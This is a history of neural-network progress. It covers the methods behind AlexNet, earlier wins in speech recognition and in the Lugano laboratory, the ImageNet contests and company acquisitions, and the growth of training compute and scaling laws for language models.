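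Dropout was newer. Hinton's group, including Krizhevsky and Sutskever, published it in July 2012, less than three months before the contest results. For each training example, the program switches off a random half of the units in a layer. Because any other unit may be off, each unit has to learn something useful by itself. In testing, all the units are on, and the program halves their outputs so that the next layer receives totals of about the same size as in training. The effect is close to averaging a huge number of networks that share their weights. People already knew that averaging separately trained networks reduced errors, but each extra network took days to train, whereas dropout only doubled the training time of a single network. In 1990 Stephen Hanson had proposed a related idea, adding random noise to the weights during training, but few people took it up.

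The AlexNet paper gives no error rate for the network without dropout, only the remark that it overfitted substantially. AlexNet used dropout only in its first two fully connected layers, which hold most of the weights, so a cruder solution to overfitting was to remove those layers. When Zeiler and Fergus did this to a very similar network in 2013, its error rose by only about four percentage points. A network without those layers or dropout would probably still have won the 2012 contest.

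### Training one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published a method that gets around vanishing gradients by training deep networks one layer at a time. The first layer learns to model the pictures without labels, the second layer trains on the first layer's outputs, and so on. During this stage, no error signal crosses more than one layer. Backpropagation with labels then adjusts the whole network, starting from weights that already pick out useful features. Schmidhuber had used a similar scheme for recurrent networks in 1991. Each network learned to predict its input and passed on only what it had failed to predict.

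The measured benefit of pretraining on handwritten digits was small. The pretrained network of 2006 had an error rate of 1.25% on MNIST without using the layout of the pixels or distorted copies of the training images, against 1.4% for an SVM. With convolutional networks and elastically distorted copies, Ranzato and colleagues reached 0.39% using pretraining, and Simard's group had reached 0.40% without it, a difference of one digit in the test set of 10,000.

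In early 2010 it was still reasonable to think pretraining was essential. Glorot and Bengio cited experiments in which its benefit persisted even with very large training sets. But their own results were evidence against this, since better activation functions and starting weights closed much of the gap between pretrained networks and those trained without it. A year later *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks*, by Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Bengio, reported that ReLU networks reached their best performance without pretraining when they had large labelled datasets.

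Krizhevsky and colleagues trained AlexNet without unsupervised pretraining to keep their experiments simple, although they expected it to help. Pretraining can still help when labels are scarce, but AlexNet didn't need it, so the field did not have to wait for that 2006 method to build such a network.

### AlexNet's tests of its own parts

Krizhevsky and colleagues also reported how much several parts of the design reduced the error. Top-1 error counts only the model's best guess.

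| Part of the design | Top-1 gain (points) | Top-5 gain (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging five networks | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Any one of the middle layers | about 2 | not given |
| Second graphics card, with twice the filters | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| Averaging ten crops of each test picture | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Response normalisation | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Random changes of lighting | over 1 | not given |
| Overlapping pooling | 0.4 | 0.3 |

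Pooling layers keep only the largest output in each small block, and AlexNet's blocks overlapped slightly. Response normalisation damps a filter's output where neighbouring filters also respond strongly. It didn't last, and the Oxford team that built VGG, a leading network of 2014, dropped it after finding no benefit.

No one item in the table accounts for much of the single network's eight-point lead over the runner-up. If the gains add up, a network without the second card, the ten crops, normalisation and overlapping pooling would have had a top-5 error of about 22%, still four points better than the runner-up. This estimate is rough because the team measured some gains on the 2010 pictures and others on the 2012 ones, and the gains may partly overlap. The table also leaves out ReLU, dropout and the random training crops, which probably mattered most.

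### Plain backpropagation, given enough time

Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010), in *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, tested whether deep networks needed new methods. Their networks used the stretched tanh from 1998, random starting weights between −0.05 and 0.05, and ordinary backpropagation with a step size that shrank over time. They did not use shared filters, pretraining, ReLU or dropout. They trained the networks on a GTX 280 graphics card, which was about 40 times as fast as a standard processor, and for every pass they generated new copies of all 60,000 digits, distorted by affine and elastic transformations.

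| Hidden layers | Weights (millions) | Training time (hours) | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.3 | 23 | 0.49% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 44 | 0.46% |
| 4 | 6.7 | 67 | 0.41% |
| 5 | 12.1 | 115 | 0.35% |
| 9 | 8.9 | 108 | 0.44% |

The best network made 35 mistakes, compared with 39 and 40 for the previous records. That lead is small enough to be due to chance, but it was remarkable that such a plain method could match the earlier records, which came from convolutional networks, one of them pretrained. Averaging seven networks of the best design later lowered the error to 0.31%, according to *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011).

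Cireşan and colleagues asked why nobody had published on big plain networks before. They answered that deep networks had seemed no better than shallow ones, and that training them properly on an ordinary processor would take weeks or months. The second reason probably helps explain the first. The team's networks fell below 1% error in under two hours on a graphics card, which would have taken about three days on a processor running at a fortieth of the speed. Simard's two-layer network had already reached 0.7%, so a researcher who stopped after three days would have concluded that extra layers were useless. The full run took 115 hours on the card and would have taken about six months on the processor. A speech researcher who tried a deep network on TIMIT for a few days in 2006 could have made the same mistake.

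The altered copies were just as important as the long training, because they gave the network a practically endless supply of new examples. In a small rerun, cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp*, the error was 1.17% with altered copies and about 2.0% to 2.2% without. The rerun's network has two hidden layers and about 536,000 weights, less than a twentieth of the original's, and trains for 80 seconds on a modern laptop. Because this is a single run of a much smaller network, it supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

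Cireşan's team concluded that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. They had a strong case for handwritten digits, but the experiment doesn't prove that the same simple method would have won on ImageNet. Photographs vary much more than digits, and elastically distorting a front view of a dog can't produce a view from behind.

### Rebuilding a network from 1989

In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a former director of AI at Tesla, rebuilt the digit-reading network that LeCun's group had described in 1989, then improved it one step at a time. The original network had about 10,000 weights and trained for three days on a Sun workstation, using 7,291 digits of 16 × 16 pixels. Karpathy's version trained in 90 seconds on a laptop. The original data seem to be lost, so he shrank MNIST digits to the same size and tested on 2,007 of them. LeCun's group had reported a test error of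 5.0% in 1989.

| Version | Training digits | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 design, rebuilt | 7,291 | 4.09% |
| + newer error function | 7,291 | 4.38% |
| + AdamW | 7,291 | 3.59% |
| + copies shifted by up to one pixel, more passes | 7,291 | 2.19% |
| + dropout and ReLU, more passes | 7,291 | 1.59% |
| 1989 design, more passes | 50,000 | 2.74% |
| All of the later methods | 50,000 | 1.25% |

AdamW, from 2017, adapts the step size separately for each weight. Together the later methods cut the error by 2.5 points, while seven times as much data cut it by 1.35 points. The two gains overlap, since altered copies of the training data and dropout partly make up for a lack of data. Using more computing only to make extra passes through the original data brought almost no improvement. But the later methods needed those passes, which would have lengthened the 1989 run from three days to nearly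 twelve. Karpathy did not test a much larger network, which he thought would be the next source of improvement.

More than half of the gain from later methods came when Karpathy added shifted copies of the training images. Making these copies required no new discovery, and LeCun's group could have done it in 1989 if they could have spared the computer for another week. Dropout and ReLU together lowered the error rate by 0.6 points, and Karpathy found that ReLU alone made little difference in such a small network. The smallest improvements mean little, since 0.3 points is six test digits. The order in which he added the changes also affects how much of the gain is attributed to each one.

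### New methods on old machines

In 2026 a programmer trained a transformer, the design behind today's language models, on a PDP-11/34A minicomputer from the 1970s (dbrll, *ATTN/11*). The network had 1,216 weights and learned to reverse a row of eight digits. It ran in 32 kilobytes of memory, used whole-number arithmetic and looked up exponentials in a table. The first version would have taken about 6.5 hours to train. Hand-tuning a separate step size for each part of the network and rewriting the program in low-level assembly language cut this to 5.5 minutes. Hackaday's *Training A Transformer With 1970s-era Technology* (2026) reports that a 1960s IBM computer also did the training, but dbrll only estimates that training on that machine might take a week.

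A programmer in 1975 could therefore have run a tiny transformer, given the design. But dbrll knew in advance that the design would work, checked the arithmetic on modern software and had help from AI tools. The 1975 programmer would also have struggled to see the point, because a few lines of ordinary code can reverse eight digits.

Small tests can also hide a method's value, as in Karpathy's result with ReLU. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared a modern transformer with an LSTM and with a transformer that lacked the improvements made since 2017. At small scale, the measured improvements added up to little. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with more computing power, while many other improvements helped about equally at every size. If the same was true of image networks, a researcher in 2000 could have tried the right idea on a small network, seen no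 benefit and reasonably moved on.

### Which methods were undiscovered

| Method | Published by | First clear success in a deep network | Necessary to beat hand-designed features in 2012? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh with scaled starting weights | 1998 | 1998 | no, given ReLU |
| Altered copies | 1996 | 1998 | probably |
| ReLU | 1969 | 2009–2011 | no, but training takes about six times as long without it |
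| Layer-by-layer pretraining | 1991 (recurrent networks), 2006 | 2006 | no |
| Dropout | 2012 | 2012 | probably not |

Only dropout was still undiscovered in the late 2000s, and a smaller network could probably have worked without it. Researchers had published the other methods by 2006, most of them much earlier, but nobody had combined them in a large network trained on a large set of photographs. The last column is partly guesswork because it relies on tests of individual components and on results from digit recognition.

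A team that stuck with tanh would have had to wait a few more years for a practical run. If tanh makes training six times slower, a full AlexNet run takes about ten months on a 2006 graphics card and four months on a GTX 280. A version with a tenth of the computation would have taken about a month on the older card and two weeks on the newer one. Its error, estimated at 21% to 24% with dropout, would have been higher without it, so the network would have beaten the 2012 runner-up only narrowly and the 2010 winner by more. A team that tried ReLU could have finished the full run in seven weeks on the 2006 card, if the network fit in memory. Switching from tanh to ReLU takes a few lines of code, but in 2006 hardly anyone had a reason to think it would matter.

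## From the first successes to the rush, 2006 to 2014

In 2006 hardly anyone had a reason to train a large neural network on photographs. By early 2012 there were several good reasons to do so, and speech researchers had already started using neural networks for their own reasons. Most vision researchers waited for the ImageNet result that autumn, and most of the contest's entrants switched to neural networks within a year of it.

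### The revival of 2006

The 2006 paper on pretraining by Hinton, Osindero and Teh reported a gain on handwritten digits that was too small to give researchers a reason to change fields. It attracted attention because it offered an explanation for earlier failures. Many researchers thought deep networks were nearly impossible to train, and pretraining seemed to get around the difficulty. That year Hinton and his student Ruslan Salakhutdinov also published a paper in *Science* describing deep networks that compress a picture into a short code and rebuild it from the code, with much less loss than the standard statistical method.

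Pretraining later proved less important than it had seemed, for both speech and images. In *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012) gave the shared view of speech groups at Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM. They credited pretraining with reviving interest in deep networks for speech, but concluded that most of the improvement had come from other changes. Pretraining therefore got people to try deep networks again, this time on much faster computers, even though later networks did without it.

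### Speech recognition switches first

The standard speech recognisers of the 2000s combined a hidden Markov model with a Gaussian mixture model, which used a sum of bell curves to score how well each slice of audio matched each possible sound. The deep networks replaced only the mixture model, so a company could test one without rebuilding the rest of its system.

The Toronto group started with TIMIT, which was small enough to try many variations on. In 2009 they trained their networks on graphics cards using CUDA, and Hinton was surprised at how good the results were. According to Understanding AI, he told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy Nvidia cards and then asked Nvidia for a free one, but the company refused.

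The improvement on TIMIT was real but modest. In the results that Hinton and colleagues collected, a six-layer network misidentified 22.4% of speech sounds with pretraining and 23.4% without it, compared with 24.4% for the best of the older methods. But a carefully tuned conventional system had an error rate of 21.7%, so a sceptic could have attributed the gain to tuning. The network's error rate fell to 20.7% when it had more layers and took less heavily processed sound as input, an early sign that it could learn better features than the ones engineers had designed.

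Microsoft and Google then built larger networks based on those that had worked for TIMIT. The table gives the share of words each system got wrong, or of whole sentences for Bing.

| Task | Hours of training speech | Standard system | Deep network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard telephone calls | 309 | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Google Voice Input | 5,870 | 16.0% | 12.3% | 23% |
| Bing voice search | 24 | 36.2% | 30.4% | 16% |
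| YouTube | 1,400 | 52.3% | 47.6% | 9% |
| English broadcast news | 50 | 18.8% | 17.5% | 7% |

The standard system for Google Voice Input had trained on far more speech than the network, so that row probably understates the difference.

The Switchboard tests also show how much each change helped. A network with one hidden layer, given a single slice of sound at a time, got 29.4% of words wrong, which was worse than the standard system. Adding the five slices on either side lowered this to 25.7%. Spreading about the same number of weights over seven hidden layers lowered it to 19.6%, and relabelling the training slices with the improved system lowered it by another point. Pretraining contributed less than a point. Anyone who had repeated the one-layer experiments of the 1990s would have found little reason for excitement. The deep version did as well as a conventional system trained on more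 than six times as much speech.

Li Deng and Dong Yu of Microsoft had organised a workshop with Hinton on deep learning for speech in 2009. Sevilla and colleagues judge that between then and early 2012 most of the subfield came to expect major advances from deep networks. This was a quick change for a field that had kept to one basic design for decades. Speech groups had plenty of data and companies willing to pay for fewer errors, and they could see the gain on their existing test recordings.

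### Contest wins in Lugano

Cireşan and Meier, who worked in Schmidhuber's laboratory in Lugano, Switzerland, moved from plain networks for digits to convolutional networks. In a 2011 contest in San Jose, programs had to identify 43 kinds of traffic sign in photographs. The Lugano networks got 0.56% wrong, about half the error rate of human test subjects, according to Schmidhuber's *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014). The closest neural network competitor, from LeCun's group, made three times as many errors, and the best method without a neural network made six times as many. Schmidhuber adds that traffic signs are a highly restricted domain and that children were still much better at recognising things in general.

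In February 2012, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported record results on images of digits, letters and toys and on small photographs, achieved by averaging the outputs of several networks. Each network was trained by ordinary backpropagation on graphics cards, without pretraining. Training the 25 networks for traffic signs took 37 hours on four cards.

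Their test on handwritten Chinese characters came closest to ImageNet in size, with about 939,000 training examples in 3,755 categories, against ImageNet's 1.2 million in 1,000. All the earlier methods on this collection first extracted features from the characters, while the network worked from raw pixels. The network misclassified 6.5% of the characters, against 10.0% for the best earlier method. Without the graphics cards, training would have taken more than a year.

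Seven months before the ImageNet contest, learned features had already beaten hand-designed ones in a published result on nearly a million labelled pictures in thousands of categories. In the same report, the error on CIFAR-10 fell from 18.5% to 11.2%. CIFAR-10 consists of thumbnails of real photographs with cluttered backgrounds, so this result partly answers a vision researcher who might object that characters are flat, appear on a plain background and are always seen from the front.

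### Google's 16,000 processor cores

Google's experiment used far more hardware. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) describes a network trained without labels on random frames from YouTube videos, using a cluster of thousands of machines. Some of its units learned to respond to human faces, human bodies or cat faces. Newspapers focused on the cats, but the network's result on ImageNet mattered more. After further training with labels, it reached 15.8% accuracy on pictures in 20,000 categories, a relative improvement of 70%, which implies a previous best of about 9%.

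This neural network did well on ImageNet before AlexNet, but it convinced few vision researchers. It still misclassified 84% of the pictures. Hardly anyone outside a large company could repeat an experiment that took 16,000 cores, so a university group had no practical reason to respond. The project also seemed to support the view that progress would come from learning on unlabelled pictures, whereas AlexNet soon succeeded by training only on labelled ones.

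### The contest from 2010 to 2014

The number of teams entering the ImageNet competition fell from eleven in 2010 to four in 2011, according to the organisers' history by Russakovsky and colleagues (2014), *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*. These counts cover all of each year's tasks. The table combines their figures for the winning entries, which are top-5 errors for models trained on the supplied data.

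| Year | Teams | Winner | Error | Reduction from the previous winner | Teams using deep networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 11 | NEC and partners | 28.2% | – | none |
| 2011 | 4 | Xerox | 25.8% | 9% | none |
| 2012 | 6 | Toronto | 16.4% | 36% | one |
| 2013 | 24 | Clarifai | 11.7% | 29% | the vast majority |
| 2014 | 36 | Google | 6.7% | 43% | almost all |

The Toronto team also won the 2012 task of locating the object in each picture, with an error of 34.2% against 50.0% for Oxford. Its method for drawing a box around the object was cruder than its rivals', so the lead came from recognising the objects better.

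Krizhevsky presented the classification result to a full room in Florence that October. Fei-Fei Li had flown in from California, although she had a baby at home and had planned to skip the event. She writes that most of her colleagues saw the neural network as "a dusty artifact encased in glass". Understanding AI recounts that LeCun stood up after the talk and called AlexNet a turning point in the history of computer vision.

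### The dispute over credit

Schmidhuber thinks the usual history starts too late. In *My First Deep Learning System of 1991* (2013), he counts eight official contests that his laboratory's deep networks won between 2009 and 2012, and writes that others have since implemented "very similar techniques". Dotan and Milli date the last of the laboratory's computer-vision wins to ten days before the ImageNet results.

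The Lugano traffic-sign networks and AlexNet used similar techniques. Both were deep convolutional networks that kept only the largest output in each small block, and both trained on graphics cards, on altered copies of the pictures and without pretraining. AlexNet added ReLU and dropout, and it was much larger. Based on the published design, each traffic-sign network had about 1.5 million weights, a fortieth of AlexNet's number, and took pictures 48 pixels wide instead of 224. Krizhevsky and his co-authors acknowledged the Lugano group's earlier work, citing its near-human result on digits in their introduction.

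LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that most vision researchers had abandoned convolutional networks until the 2012 contest. They were describing when the mainstream paid attention, while Schmidhuber's complaint is about who did the work first, so both can be right. The Lugano group has the better claim to the first deep convolutional networks that won vision contests using graphics cards. The Toronto group showed that the approach worked on large photographs of a thousand kinds of object. The Lugano group did not enter any of the first three ImageNet contests. Its own report also credits older work, including convolutional networks from LeCun's group and Simard's, so it is hard to credit a single inventor.

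### Why this result persuaded people

AlexNet won by ten percentage points, but as a share of the errors, its lead was about the same as the gains that networks had already made elsewhere. The size of the win may therefore not explain why AlexNet persuaded people.

| Test | Best earlier or non-neural result | Deep network | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, 2011 | about 3.4% | 0.56% | 83% |
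| Switchboard speech | 27.4% | 18.5% | 32% |
| Chinese characters, February 2012 | 10.0% | 6.5% | 35% |
| CIFAR-10, February 2012 | 18.5% | 11.2% | 39% |
| ImageNet, 2012 | 26.2% | 16.4% | 37% |

The traffic-sign contest had already used a public test with hidden answers. ImageNet differed most clearly in its task, since vision researchers regarded recognising everyday objects in photographs, rather than road signs or digits, as their central problem. The ImageNet contest had also started as a side event of PASCAL VOC, their established contest. Strong groups from Oxford, Amsterdam, Tokyo and Xerox had entered their own best systems, so vision researchers could not dismiss the losing methods as badly built.

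Dotan and Milli argue that researchers commit to a type of model when they expect its success to carry over to other problems. They think ImageNet changed the whole discipline, when other contests had not, because it was large and varied enough to raise that expectation. Sutskever said it was clear to him that doing really well on ImageNet would mean solving image recognition. Matthew Zeiler, who won in 2013, recalled that promising speech results shortly before had not drawn the same public interest. Zeiler and Fergus soon supported the expectation by showing that features learned on ImageNet also gave the best results on the much smaller Caltech collections, which meant that even a group with a few thousand pictures had a use for a large network.

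The method was also easy to copy, since it needed two gaming cards and Krizhevsky had made his GPU code available. Others caught up quickly. Russakovsky and colleagues list classification results for 18 teams in 2013, and nine of them beat Toronto's 16.4% from the year before. One was Andrew Howard, a consultant who entered alone and scored 13.6%. Four of that year's teams cited the AlexNet paper for their method. The University of Amsterdam improved from 29.6% to 14.3% in a single year and Oxford from 27.0% to 15.2%, although the previous year's runners-up at Tokyo scored only 24.4%.

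By comparison, copying Google's experiment required a data centre, and the companies' speech results relied mostly on private recordings. A researcher who doubted AlexNet could build a competing system within months, which probably did more to spread the method than the talk in Florence.

### The companies respond

Baidu, the Chinese search company, first offered Hinton $12 million for the rights to his work, according to Technology Times's introduction to an extract from Metz's book. On a lawyer's advice, Hinton set up a company with his two students and auctioned it from a hotel room near Lake Tahoe. Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind, then a two-year-old London start-up, bid by email. Google won with $44 million, nearly four times Baidu's first offer, so competition raised the price quickly once several buyers saw the work as valuable.

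Google completed the purchase in March 2013, and that December Facebook announced that LeCun would lead its new research centre, as the blog Marginally Interesting (2014) reported. Google's Peter Norvig told MIT Technology Review that the company had attracted Hinton by offering to let him run models a hundred times bigger than anyone else's. Andrew Ng, a co-author of the 2009 paper on training networks with graphics cards, went on to lead research at Baidu. Google also bought DeepMind for £400 million, according to The Conversation's *AI cheating scandal makes machine learning sound like a sport*. That was about fifteen times what it had paid for Hinton's company, though DeepMind was a larger firm with its own research.

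These purchases are better evidence of large companies' belief in the technology than of its value, since in early 2013 nobody had earned much from recognising photographs. The same firms could have hired several neural-network groups in 2009 for a small fraction of the money, though Microsoft, Google and IBM did take an interest in the speech work well before the auction.

### The size of the jump

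AI Impacts arrived at its estimates of three, four and six years of earlier progress by dividing the improvement in 2012 by the improvement in 2011 and subtracting the one year that actually passed. For the raw error rate,

(25.8 − 16.4) ÷ (28.2 − 25.8) − 1 = 9.4 ÷ 2.4 − 1 ≈ 2.9 years

The same calculation gives 4.1 years with logarithms, which treat every halving of the error as equal progress, and 5.7 years with reciprocals, which measure how many pictures a program handles per mistake. AI Impacts was looking for jumps of more than ten years, so AlexNet did not meet its standard.

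These figures are very sensitive to the 2011 score. If the 2011 winner had scored 26.8% instead of 25.8%, the first figure would be 6.4 years, and at 24.8% it would be 1.5. The 2012 contest may also have been harder. Xerox, the 2011 winner, entered again in 2012 with a partner and did worse, scoring 27.1%. If harder pictures were the reason, AlexNet's improvement was larger than it looks.

AlexNet cut the winning error by 36% in 2012, and the next two winners cut it by another 29% and 43%. In 2015 the winner reached 3.57%, and the organisers retired the classification contest after the 2017 winner reached 2.25%, according to *Introduction to Computer Vision*. In proportional terms, 2012 was an ordinary year compared with those that followed. It looks like the start of a faster trend, which a count of years gained in a single jump doesn't capture. AI Impacts tested five untrained volunteers,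 whose median error was 19%, and by that measure AlexNet was the first program to do better than untrained people. A trained person's error was 5.1%, and programs did better than that three years after AlexNet.

### When the deep-learning era began

Sevilla and colleagues argue that the deep learning era began in 2010, rather than with AlexNet, where most histories start it. They find earlier examples of the three features they say make AlexNet look like a beginning: its size, its training on GPUs and its lead over traditional methods. Raina's and Cireşan's groups had already trained large or deep networks on graphics cards. Neural networks had beaten earlier records by large margins before 2012, on digits, traffic signs and a language task that used text from the *Wall Street Journal*. The change in speech recognition also fits the earlier date. Sevilla and colleagues' estimate of how fast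 training compute grew afterwards is almost the same with either starting year, so their analysis does not depend on the choice.

As with the use of GPUs, the earlier date fits the people building the most advanced systems better than it fits the rest of the field. Downloads of CUDA peaked in 2009 and then fell for three years, according to a *New Yorker* article that Understanding AI quotes. CUDA served all of scientific computing, so this is only indirect evidence about neural networks, but a general rush to train them on graphics cards from 2010 should have increased downloads. The methods were ready by about 2010, but most vision researchers began using them only after 2012.

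### A new ingredient or a persuasive demonstration

The rush was probably not set off by a new ingredient. Of the ingredients AlexNet used, only dropout appeared shortly before the autumn of 2012, and AlexNet could probably have won without it. The pictures, the graphics cards and the other methods were all available by 2010.

In 2011 the University of Amsterdam's team came second in the ImageNet contest with an SVM that it had trained on a GPU. The team had the pictures, a graphics card and the skill to program one, but it used them to make the older method run faster. It mainly lacked a reason to try a neural network. Without the AlexNet paper, which had not yet been published, it would also have needed months of programming and some luck with the settings to make one work. Two years later, with that paper to work from, the same group had halved its error.

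The trigger was therefore a persuasive demonstration, though it depended on a kind of public test that did not exist before 2010. The contest gave Krizhevsky his training pictures and everyone else a reason to believe the result. A network that recognised a thousand kinds of object in a private collection in 2008 might have been rejected, as the CVPR paper was.

Doubt about neural networks was reasonable for longer than it now seems. Someone who followed only vision research in 2010 would have seen good results on images of digits and toys, and poor ones on photographs. By February 2012 the networks had won on traffic signs, Chinese characters, small photographs and telephone speech, usually cutting errors by a third or more. A well-informed sceptic should by then have given a large network at least an even chance of winning on ImageNet. Those odds easily justified a few months of programming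 and two gaming cards, but only one of the six teams made the attempt.

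## The slow scaling of language models, 2017 to 2022, compared

By the mid-2010s almost nobody in AI doubted that neural networks worked, but it was unclear how much a network would improve if someone spent a thousand times as much on training it. Language models, which are networks trained to predict the next word of a text, are the best test of this. The design behind modern language models appeared in 2017, but nobody trained a very large one until about 2020, and most of the public first heard of them at the end of 2022. Rich companies that already believed in neural networks may therefore have left a second large gain unused.

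### From the transformer to ChatGPT

Most language networks before 2017 were recurrent and processed words one at a time, which left most of a GPU idle. The transformer, which a team at Google published in June 2017, processes all the words of a passage at once during training. For each word, it calculates how relevant the other words are and combines information from them in proportion to their relevance. This mainly involves multiplying large tables of numbers, which GPUs do very well.

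The models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training uses each weight about once per token, at six FLOP a time, so

training compute ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, about 670,000 times as much as AlexNet's.

| System | Published | Training compute (FLOP) | Rough cost of the final run |
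|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, larger version | June 2017 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | $1,000 |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 2 × 10²¹ | $50,000 |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.15 × 10²³ | $4.6 million |
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 5.9 × 10²³ | $3–9 million |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | not published | not published |

The cost given for GPT-3 is an outside estimate that Sevilla and colleagues quote with a warning that it is rough. The other costs are conversions at approximate cloud prices and could be off by a factor of two or three.

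GPT-2's final training run cost less than a programmer's annual salary. The model could write a few coherent paragraphs. GPT-3 could also translate, answer questions or do simple sums after seeing a few examples in its input, without further training. This much more useful ability came from a similar design with over a hundred times as many weights.

### A Go program with GPT-3's budget

In 2017, at least one company, Alphabet, could already pay for much larger training runs than the transformer's. Four months after the transformer paper, Alphabet's subsidiary DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go purely by playing against itself. GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only about 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, according to an analysis by Alex Lyzhov that Sevilla and colleagues cite. That puts AlphaGo Zero at about 2 × 10²³ FLOP,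 some 9,000 times what researchers at Google, another Alphabet subsidiary, had used for the transformer.

AlphaGo Zero cost an estimated $35 million, nearly eight times as much as GPT-3. The two estimates probably assume different prices for computing, because otherwise the cost of an operation would have fallen elevenfold in less than three years. But even at a fifth of the estimate, AlphaGo Zero would have cost more than GPT-3.

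DeepMind could not simply have switched AlphaGo Zero's machines to language. Most of the program's compute went into playing millions of practice games, which separate chips can play without exchanging results, whereas a large language model has to be spread over many chips that exchange results constantly. Go also promised publicity, and nobody could name a similar reward for predicting words. DeepMind's 2016 win over one of the world's best players had drawn enormous attention, and a stronger program was sure to draw more.

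The slowdown after AlphaGo Zero looks dramatic on paper. OpenAI had found in 2018 that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Over the 31 months from AlphaGo Zero to GPT-3, that pace would have multiplied it by

2^(31 ÷ 3.4) ≈ 560

The largest model of 2020 would then have used about 370 times as much compute as GPT-3 and, at the same price per operation, cost $1.7 billion. No company was likely to pay that for an experiment, so growth would have had to slow even if everybody had believed that larger models would perform better.

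Sevilla and colleagues instead see a separate trend of very large models that began with AlphaGo in late 2015, when a few big companies started spending far more than everyone else. Training compute for these models rose from 4 × 10²¹ FLOP to 8 × 10²³ by early 2022, doubling about every ten months. For ordinary notable models, it doubled about every six months. In the fitted trends for 2016 to 2022, the large models used about 1,300 times as much compute as the ordinary ones at the start and about 30 times as much at the end, so the rest of the field was catching up.

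AlphaGo Zero lies far above even the large-scale trend in training compute, so any comparison that starts from it makes later growth look slow. Without it and AlphaGo Master, the compute used in record-setting runs kept growing about as fast as before 2016. The large-scale trend is uncertain because it rests on fewer than twenty models that Sevilla's team first picked out by eye.

The team lists several possible reasons for the slower growth among the largest models: the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022, the difficulty of splitting a network over thousands of chips, limited budgets, and large models that companies kept to themselves. The shortage came too late to explain the slower growth in 2018 and 2019. Budgets clearly mattered at OpenAI. After training GPT-3, its researchers found that a bug had left some test material in the training data, and wrote that they could not afford to retrain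 the model. By 2022 OpenAI had reportedly received $500 million in computing credits from Microsoft, enough for about a hundred runs like GPT-3.

### What a scaling law predicts

A company is more willing to pay for a large run if small ones show what it will get. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, provided the first broad measurements of this kind. They worked at Baidu and used about 50 years of GPU time, which would have cost roughly half a million dollars to rent. They divided large training sets into pieces, starting at about 0.1% of the data and roughly doubling each time, and looked for the best size of network for each piece. In translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech, the error followed a power law:

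error = a × mᵇ

Here m is the number of training examples, a depends on the problem and the type of network, and b is a negative number that sets how quickly the error falls. The relationship is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic scales, so it is easy to extend. Theorists in the early 1990s had predicted the same form, usually with b at −0.5 or −1, but Hestness and colleagues measured values between −0.07 and −0.35.

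| Value of b | Error left after ten times the data | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| −0.07, the slowest measured | 85% | 20,000 times |
| −0.128, translation | 74% | 225 times |
| −0.35, the fastest measured | 45% | 7 times |
| −0.5, in theory | 32% | 4 times |

The measured returns were steady but much slower than the theory predicted, and the straight line held only in the middle of the range of data sizes. With very little data, a network does no better than guessing, and with enough data, its error falls to a minimum that no model can beat. A network of fixed size also stops improving once it reaches its capacity, so the model has to grow along with the data.

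The Baidu team found that better designs lowered the multiplier a in the power law for error but didn't change the exponent b. If that were always true, a new design would reduce error by the same percentage at every scale. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that the transformer's advantage over older LSTM networks grew with compute. Someone who extended the 2017 trend lines would therefore have underestimated what transformers could do.

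*A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) went on to predict error from data and model size together. In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave the version that guided GPT-3. They worked at OpenAI and measured the loss, which is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss fell as a power of model size, data and compute, with some trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. The number of layers and their width hardly mattered within a wide range. For compute spent in the best way, the relation was roughly

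loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 11%. GPT-3 used about 160 times as much compute as GPT-2, so its loss should be about 160^(−0.05) ≈ 0.78 times as high. The loss at GPT-2's compute is about 2.2, which should fall to 1.7, close to where GPT-3's published training curve ends. A loss of 2.2 is equivalent to choosing among e^2.2 ≈ 9 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 1.7 to choosing among 5.5.

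*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a constant to the formula for the loss that no amount of scale can remove, and treats a scaling law as a local fit to measurements, whose slope can change from one range to another. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a useful product. In early 2020 OpenAI could predict that GPT-3 would face 5.5 choices instead of 9, but nobody had a formula to predict whether that would be enough for it to translate or write working code.

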